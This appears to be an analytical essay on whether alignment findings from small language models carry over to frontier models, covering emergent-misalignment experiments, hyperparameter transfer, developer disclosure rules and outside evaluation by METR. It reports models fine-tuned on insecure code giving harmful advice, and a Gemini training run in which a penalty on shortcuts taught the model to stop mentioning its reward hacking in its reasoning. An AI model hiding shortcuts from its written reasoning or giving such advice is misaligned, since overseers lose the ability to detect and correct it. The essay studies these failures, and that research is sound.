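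In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about AI risk, the pessimist admits that gradient descent and natural selection differ, but says the differences do not affect the lessons he draws. Whether he is right depends on the lesson. Humans are a counterexample to the claim that selecting a system for its results always produces a system that wants those results, and one counterexample is enough to refute it without comparing mechanisms. Pope uses the same kind of argument when he infers from the brain that a learner can manage with far less data than GPT-4 needed.

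We would need to know much more to forecast how likely a particular training method is to give a model unintended goals. We would have to know how strongly each process favours substitute goals and how well later training corrects them. Byrnes makes nearly the same distinction in his 2025 essay. He accepts evolution as an existence proof, but thinks that learning algorithms in general are too broad a category to support predictions about a specific one. Soares's claim is a forecast rather than an existence proof, and so is the hope that AI systems will acquire stable values because people do.

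A commenter on *The evolution argument sucks* ranks human reward learning above evolution as a source of evidence, because its mechanism is closer to that of AI training, and ranks experiments on language models above both. Researchers can't rerun human evolution with a different selection pressure or raise the same child twice with different rewards, but they can retrain a small network under different conditions.

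## Does anyone know which mechanisms separate small networks from frontier models?

A small language model has far more in common with a frontier model than a child or an evolving species does. Both are usually transformers, networks built largely from attention heads. Both learn to predict text by gradient descent, and developers then post-train them. Researchers can also test a finding on models of many sizes in between before applying it to a frontier model.

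Even if size were the only difference, reweighting could not carry a finding from small networks to frontier models. An analyst could add size to the selection diagram and point the only S-node at it, as with age when New Yorkers were older than Angelenos. The age correction worked because the Los Angeles trial included old people and measured how they responded. Experiments on small networks include no large networks whose results could be reweighted, so the analyst has to know how the effect changes with size.

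### What else differs

| Difference | Typical small experiment | Frontier model | Why a finding might not carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Millions to a few billion weights | Probably hundreds of billions or more | A larger model may learn something different from the same examples |
| Architecture | Every weight helps process every token | Often a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token | The same training may change different parts of the network |
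| Text for the first stage of training | Less of it, and often older | Much more, including recent writing about AI | The model may have read about the experiment |
| Post-training | Little or none, or a simple public recipe | Long and elaborate | The model starts the experiment with different behaviour |
| Training for reasoning | Often none | Extensive | The model may work out what a test rewards |
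| Tool use | Usually none | Extensive | The model can do things that a single written answer can't reveal |

Models rarely differ in only one of these ways. A developer's newest model may be larger than its predecessor, trained on newer text and post-trained differently, so comparing the two can't show which change mattered. Any of these changes might matter. Post-training, for example, made models worse at predicting the behavior of the people in Psych-201. Size can affect how dependable a component is. Rivière and Trott (2025) found in *Start Making Sense(s)* that attention heads that pick out clues to an ambiguous word's meaning were more robust to altered sentences in a model with 410 million weights than in one with 14 million.

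### A transfer that theory supports

Before training a network, developers choose settings such as the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the weights. Trying many values on a frontier model would cost too much, so developers would like to find the best settings on a narrow network, one with few neurons per layer, and copy them to a wide one. But when networks are set up in the usual way, the best learning rate changes with width.

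A neuron in a middle layer multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results:

y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + ... + w_nx_n

The weights start out random, so these terms partly cancel, but a training step tends to move all the weights so that their changes push y the same way and add up. With Adam, a common form of gradient descent, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate. If that is 0.001 and every input has size 1, one step changes y by 0.1 in a network 100 neurons wide and by 10 in one 10,000 neurons wide. Dividing the learning rate by 100 would fix this for the wider network's middle layers, but the first layer would then learn too slowly, because its number of inputs does not grow with width.

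The maximal-update parametrization scales each layer's initial weights and learning rate separately, so that training changes every layer by a similar amount at any width. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) used it to tune settings on a model with 40 million weights and apply them to one with 6.7 billion. This was a prediction, because the researchers chose the settings before they trained the large model.

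The researchers assumed that the settings affect training in the same way in narrow and wide networks, and they had a mathematical argument for this as well as experiments. Under the usual rules, narrow and wide networks respond differently to the same learning rate, so the researchers changed the rules to make the responses similar, much as the US government ran its radio-frequency auctions under rules that had worked in the laboratory.

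The argument applies only where its assumptions hold. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), the original version dealt only with width. Researchers have since extended it to depth, the number of layers, and tried it on mixtures of experts. They have also found that the settings carry over mainly in the early stages of training. For longer runs, developers have to adjust weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. *Maximal Update Parametrization and Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer for Fourier Neural Operators* (2025) derives new rules for networks that grow by representing more wave frequencies instead of by adding neurons. All of this work concerns how to train a network well, so it gives no reason to expect that a large model will be as honest as a small one.

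### Emergent misalignment at different sizes

Nobody has a comparable theory for how training on harmful examples changes a model's behaviour. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on thousands of examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Anyone who expects the same result in another model assumes that the other model generalises from narrow training data in the same way as GPT-4o.

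In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and measured the effect as the difference between the two. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Only two of the open models, with 235 and 671 billion weights, became misaligned in each of two training runs. Across all 13 models, the strength of the effect correlated with size at .67, mainly because of the models with more than 200 billion weights. All 12 models that they trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, and the correlation with size rose to .90.

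Size may not be the whole explanation. The 671-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-V3.1, has a base model of the same size. On a ten-point scale, training on insecure code worsened the assistant's behaviour by an average of 3.7 points and the base model's by 1.8. This suggests an S-node for post-training as well, though there were only two runs of each model.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight smaller open models on 13 harmful datasets. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and discrimination, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. If r is the rate of misbehaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their score is

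(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model misbehaves every time.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 0.220 |
| Ministral 3 | 14 | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 | 0.001 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 0.306 |

They found no clear relation with size. None of these models has more than 70 billion weights, so this doesn't contradict the correlation that Schreiber and Goldstein found. But the result shows that small models can be quite susceptible, depending on the training data and the test. For example, after training on insecure code, the eight models gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight questions that Betley and colleagues used, yet their score for discrimination averaged 0.18.

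The evidence conflicts even within a model family. In the table, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model is slightly more susceptible than the 32-billion-parameter one. But Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier study in which bad medical advice made the 32-billion-parameter model misbehave about 42% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter model at most 9%.

Qwen3.8 may have scored near zero mainly because fine-tuning changed it less than the other models, rather than because of its values. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones. Only 16 of this model's 64 layers use ordinary attention, and the LoRA weights did not reach the mechanism that replaces it in the other 48. In a selection diagram, the S-node for this difference would point to the change that training makes in the network, and a different fine-tuning method might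 remove the difference.

Low but non-zero rates of misalignment are also hard to interpret. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on harmless aesthetic preferences, and 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Earlier work reported rates below 10% for some Llama and Gemma models trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports. Without a control, a rate that low might come from fine-tuning in general rather than from the dangerous advice. Domingues and colleagues did have controls for 12 of their 13 datasets, which paired the same prompts with good answers, and those controls showed almost no effect.

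Researchers have therefore confirmed emergent misalignment in many models, but they did it by fine-tuning and testing each one rather than by predicting the result in advance. The six older models in the table have an average score of 0.29, and a forecast based on that figure would have been badly wrong about both of the newest models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8. The apparent threshold at 200 billion weights would make a better prediction if someone tested it on large models that Schreiber and Goldstein did not use to find it.

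Size also doesn't affect all misbehaviour in the same way. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes training Qwen3 models over several rounds on their own responses to harmful requests with the cue "Excellent" added. This made larger models more compliant with such requests, and the increase grew steadily with size. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, became less compliant, so testing it alone would have wrongly suggested that the training reduces compliance in larger models too. In *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests models acting as agents, misbehaviour fell with size, from 18.5% of the time for GPT-5.4 nano to 14.3% for GPT-5.4 mini and 12.5% for the full model. But OpenAI may have trained the three differently, so size might not be the cause.

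### Looking for the mechanism

Emergent misalignment would be easier to predict if researchers knew how it worked in even one model. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that only some harmful datasets change a model's internal activity in the same direction, although some earlier studies had reported a direction shared across datasets. In the model Olmo, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (.77, where 1 means identical), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it behave worse. So even within one network, two datasets can produce what looks like the same effect through different mechanisms.

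Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested two other claims. The first was that the weights change direction abruptly as misalignment sets in. They saw this in one phase of training but not in later ones, so the change did not reliably track behaviour. The second was that a little good advice quickly realigns the model. Forty good examples seemed to do this, and even to protect the model against further bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

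Li and colleagues' other main result is more promising for transfer. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal activity on each test question and measured its distance from the average for the training questions. The fine-tuned model tended to misbehave more on questions closer to that average. The correlation between distance and misbehaviour averaged −.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They report the layer that predicted best in each case, which somewhat inflates the average, although many other layers also predicted misbehaviour.

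This resembles the transport formula for a biological marker. A researcher could learn from small models how distance relates to misbehaviour, measure the distances in a larger model, and forecast which questions will lead it to misbehave, without giving it any harmful training. The forecast assumes that the relation is the same in the small and larger models. Li and colleagues tested only models with between 14 and 32 billion weights, so their results can't show whether the relation holds in a much larger one.

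Schreiber and Goldstein came closest to carrying a finding about emergent misalignment from open models to a commercial one. When training on insecure code misaligned open models, the misalignment appeared late, after the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task, so stopping early avoided most of it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) similarly found that misalignment usually rose as the model's error on its training data fell. OpenAI doesn't let customers save GPT-4o partway through fine-tuning, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate to 3% of its default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task.

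The result supports the assumption that overtraining also causes the misalignment in GPT-4o, at least for insecure code. Early stopping would probably fail for medical advice, because misalignment appeared early there in the open models, and stopping in time to prevent it always meant losing more than a tenth of what they would have learned. Nobody can yet draw a complete selection diagram for emergent misalignment, because it is unclear which variables belong in it.

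### Carrying fixes to larger models

Instead of relying on a diagram, a developer can sometimes test a fix at several model sizes. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used teams of AI agents to look for training methods that reduce ten failures, such as deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. The agents worked on open models with 2 to 7 billion weights. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents then tried to improve on its scores on several tests.

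For each failure, the researchers took the leading methods and chose the one that did best on a test the agents had never seen. They then ran it on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvement held for all ten failures. The researchers had not used the larger models to choose the methods, so they were predicting that the improvement would carry over. That prediction assumed the same training would change behaviour in the same direction in both models, and the main evidence for it beforehand was that each method worked on several different tests. Using several tests seems to matter. When agents tried to reduce one failure using a single test, their best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on that test, but it closed only 2% on a second test and widened the gap by 12% on a third.

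All ten fixes lowered the small models' scores on a test of following instructions, five of them by about 10 to 12 percentage points, though with samples this small the drops could be partly noise. The models in these tests also differ in size by less than a factor of five, while DeepSeek-V3.1 is more than 300 times as large as a 2-billion-parameter model.

Chen and colleagues also worked on a production model, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 searched afresh for training data that would improve this model, rather than reusing the small-model methods. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model.

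This shows that the search procedure works on a frontier model, which is useful to a company that can repeat the search there. It isn't evidence that a fix found in a small model would have worked there. The 65% may be slightly optimistic, since it is the best of many attempts on the kind of test that guided the search. Anthropic also notes that the researchers did not check whether the gains survive the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that frontier models normally undergo.

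An earlier project did try to carry a method straight to a production model, but failed. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weak model's imperfect judgements. The agents worked with models of 0.5 billion and 4 billion weights. One of their best methods closed 78% of the gap between the weak model's performance and what the strong model could achieve when trained on correct answers. With Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production systems, the same method improved the result by half a point, which could easily be chance.

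The method uses the strong model's preference between two answers to correct the weak model's mistakes, so it assumes that these preferences are informative, as they were in the 4-billion-parameter model. On Anthropic's production data, the preferences were too weak to help. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the preferences badly by making the model choose A or B in a single token, so a better way of asking might still make the method work.

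Steel's advice to compare the stages where differences are likely would have helped here. The researchers could have measured the preferences in Sonnet 4 before running the whole method. They had a hint of where to look, because another of the agents' methods relied on the strong model's own answers and had worked for mathematics but failed for code, where those answers were much less accurate.

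## Who can see enough of how frontier models are trained to judge what differs?

Wen and colleagues could have checked Claude Sonnet 4's preferences in advance because they had access to Anthropic's production systems. Most people who apply findings to frontier models have no such access. To decide where the S-nodes go when comparing a small model with a frontier model, or two frontier models, an analyst has to know how both models were made, and developers keep most of that private.

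### What an analyst would have to see

An analyst would want to see the text each model learned from and the rewards that later shaped its behaviour. The order of the post-training stages matters too, because a later stage can undo the effects of an earlier one. Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, show when a behaviour appeared. Experiments on the finished network's internals require the final weights. Companies also usually put their own instructions before the user's message, so the same weights can behave differently in two products.

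| | Company staff | Outside evaluators | EU regulators | Users of open-weight models | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Those who work on it | Rarely | Description on request | Usually not | A summary |
| Rewards | Those who design them | What the company shares | Description on request | Usually not | A general description |
| Post-training stages | Those who run them | What the company shares | Description on request | Sometimes, in outline | A general description |
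| Checkpoints | Yes | By agreement | Perhaps, in an investigation | Often only the base and final models | No |
| Final weights | A few people | They mostly use the model without holding its weights | Can request access to the model | Yes | No |
| Deployed instructions | Yes | By agreement | On request | They write their own | Some companies publish them |

The column for company staff is generous, since a person who designs rewards may know little about how colleagues filtered the training text.

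### Weights without a training record

Anyone who downloads two open models can run the same experiment on both, such as editing a component in each, and compare the results. That is enough to support many claims about how the finished models work, but not claims about training. Suppose that bad medical advice makes one open model misbehave and barely affects another. Researchers can look for the difference inside the two networks, but they can't tell whether it arose because the first model was trained on more angry arguments or because the second received extra safety training. They would need to know this to predict how the same advice would affect a third model.

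Binz and colleagues faced the same limit when they compared base models with assistants. Post-training has many parts, and researchers can't tell from the weights which part made the assistants worse at predicting people.

A few developers publish nearly everything about how their models are trained. The research group EleutherAI trained Pythia models of different sizes on the same text in the same order, and released 154 checkpoints of each. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text, code and checkpoints of its Olmo models, along with the post-training data. Researchers can intervene on the training process by going back to a checkpoint, removing some of the text, and resuming training to see what changes.

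Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, could separate the effects of recipes and training text because both were public. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a recipe for building a model and a collection of text, then trained models on different combinations. Better text reduced the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. An analyst comparing a 2019 model with a 2025 one would have reason to look closely at the training text.

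Their largest models used about 10^19 arithmetic operations. California's law on frontier models covers models starting at 10^26, ten million times as many. They also measured ability with ten fairly easy benchmarks and left out post-training, so the balance between text and recipe could be quite different in a frontier model.

The larger problem is that even complete records of Olmo describe only one side of a comparison with a frontier model.

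### What companies have to disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers changed many of the questions and added companies between editions, so the fall doesn't simply mean that companies became more secretive. Training data and computing power were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

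A point on the index may also be of little use to someone drawing a selection diagram. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of the 2025 edition, gives Google a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how sites can opt out. This helps website owners, but it doesn't reveal what data Google trained its models on.

Companies' own documents are often just as general about post-training. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* mentions "vetted instruction tuning data" and "novel reinforcement learning techniques", phrases that could accurately describe very different training. Even such documents have sometimes arrived late. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, apparently breaking promises to governments, including at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

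The European Union's AI Act goes further than these voluntary measures. Since 2 August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request. The documentation must cover the training methods, main design choices, what the model is designed to optimise for, and where the data came from and how the developer filtered it. This is much of what an analyst would want. The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, including by requesting access to a model, but developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

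The public gets much less under the Act. Developers must publish a summary of the training content, and in its template for that summary, the Commission asks larger companies to list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by how much text they took. A reader can learn from this list that a model was trained on a particular newspaper's site, but not which articles the developer kept or how many times it trained the model on them.

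California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, for each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and outside evaluators' role in it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't require them to describe the training data or the rewards, and they can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. An outsider could learn a fair amount from these documents about what a company thinks its model might do, but rather little about how the company made it.

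### A penalty that reached a model's reasoning

None of these documents would be likely to reveal a difference like the one in a recent case at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that penalized the model for taking shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well, so the model could reduce the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts there.

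Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives the figures in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

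Suppose a researcher had studied the model at the start of the run and found that reading its reasoning exposes almost nine in ten shortcuts. That finding would be badly wrong for the model at the end of the run, which mentioned fewer than two thirds of its shortcuts. A correct selection diagram needs an S-node on the written reasoning, but nobody outside Google could have known to draw it. Someone who could read the reasoning but did not know about the penalty would have seen fewer mentions of shortcuts and might well have concluded that the model had become more honest.

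Google describes this as a small run that was "not part of any production model", so it isn't evidence of a hidden flaw in Gemini 4 Argon. It matters here because the difference arose by mistake. Documentation of a developer's design choices, which the AI Act requires, would not include a mistake the developer hadn't noticed.

Outsiders can sometimes find a difference by testing. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that people learned this only after the model came out because the benchmark didn't exist yet. But a test like this shows how a model behaves, not whether a reward, the training text or something else caused that behavior.

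At other times the press is the only source. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch, the news site The Information reported in September that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth". In this design, a network typically passes its internal values through the same layers several times before it writes anything. Researchers shouldn't have to learn about this difference from a leak, because findings about what a model's written reasoning reveals might not carry over to such a model.

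### What OpenAI's training losses revealed

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, figures that companies normally keep private. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. It is the same average of −ln p that Binz and colleagues used to score predictions of human choices. All 13 losses were measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

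METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, could then analyse the figures itself. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or about seven times as fast.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although almost three years separated them. He infers that most of OpenAI's progress between them came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. After GPT-5.2, pretraining also improved a great deal. An analyst carrying a finding from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 therefore has a reason to expect differences in both pretraining and post-training.

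The figures don't show what changed in pretraining. In *gw's Shortform*, the commenter gw (2026) objects that METR should have considered a fairly ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The commenter supports this with public remarks by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and outside estimates of how long large training runs take. The explanation is plausible, and the curve alone can't rule it out. People who worked on those models could presumably say how much of it is true.

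A single number can also hide a difference completely, because two base models trained on different text may have the same loss, especially if the test covers only code. The number leaves out post-training too. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, largely because of reinforcement learning.

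Still, publication by one company may encourage others. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to follow OpenAI's example. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and acknowledged that labs rarely share this kind of data. Comparing models across the two companies is harder than comparing models within one. Mowshowitz explains that the scores also depend on how each developer splits text into tokens and on what data it uses.

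### How far to trust insiders

Many of the differences that matter are visible only to people inside the company. Google's staff could find the misplaced penalty because they had the run's records and a second run to compare it with. Ignoring such testimony just because it comes from an interested party would be foolish, and in this case Google voluntarily published something mildly embarrassing.

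But that interest exists, and it can affect what the public hears. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on whether AI was speeding up its research, and gave METR a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement was consistent with the private estimate but left out most of the doubt.

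Insiders may also not know what a change in training did. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining the pace of progress at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also quite uncertain how to combine it.

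Asking more employees doesn't necessarily help. METR had earlier reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. People can also be wrong about their own work. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower.

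Insiders' testimony is also limited because it usually covers one company. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's scores on a capability index had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two possible explanations for the gap, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. An Anthropic employee couldn't choose between these explanations without knowing how OpenAI and Google train their models.

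Comparing companies can also suggest causes that are hard to see from inside one of them. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, on the page *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), notes that OpenAI's models had a similar speed-up in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and AI agents were still too weak to have helped much. Anthropic's might be the same speed-up arriving a year later. This is a guess from sparse public scores, and METR had seen evidence that nostalgebraist had not, but it would be worth testing against both companies' training records.

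### What confidential access can fix

Companies have serious reasons for keeping these records private. Training methods cost a great deal to develop, and a rival could copy them from a good description. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that publishing even the losses "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers, which people who worry about a race between companies might welcome on safety grounds. Details of a model's safeguards could also help someone get around them.

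These reasons are stronger for some facts than for others. The proportions of different kinds of text in a company's training data may be a valuable secret. Knowing whether training applied any penalty to a model's written reasoning is much less valuable to a competitor, and Google disclosed this about Gemini without revealing how to build it. Trade secrecy therefore doesn't justify withholding everything.

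An obvious compromise is to show the records to an outside evaluator in confidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored those models. The companies had no right to approve the final report.

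Such access can reveal that a public statement leaves out too much. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in July was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had little basis for the second judgement.

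Confidential access doesn't let other researchers check the reasoning or draw their own diagrams. When METR assessed Anthropic's progress, it could share its broad conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it depended partly on what the company chose to show it. A researcher with a finding from a small open model has to trust METR's conclusions, even though METR was not asked about that finding.

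Confidential access also helps less with comparing companies than one might hope. In the pilot, METR saw four companies' models within a few weeks, but it writes that it tried not to invite comparisons of their capabilities or safety. Until a company had approved the use of its private information, it could leave the pilot without the public knowing. METR acknowledges that it needs good working relationships with the companies and that this affected its judgements. It limits details of non-public models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by code names. This sensibly protects secrets but makes it harder for anyone to put two companies' models in the same selection diagram.

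### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a lot from conversations with staff, so what staff feel free to tell them matters. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

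The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. OpenAI could have a fair complaint even if everything the three told METR was true and useful, because a company that can't control its confidential information may stop letting evaluators in. Whoever is right, employees who have seen three colleagues dismissed may answer an evaluator's questions more cautiously or wait for a lawyer to approve their answers, and the evaluator then can't tell what was left out.

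Whistleblower law helps only a little here. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing employees who work on serious safety risks for reporting a substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of SB 53 itself, to California's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. The protection doesn't extend to reports made to private evaluators such as METR. It also wouldn't cover most of what an analyst needs to know, such as whether two models were trained with different rewards, because such information doesn't usually reveal a catastrophic danger.
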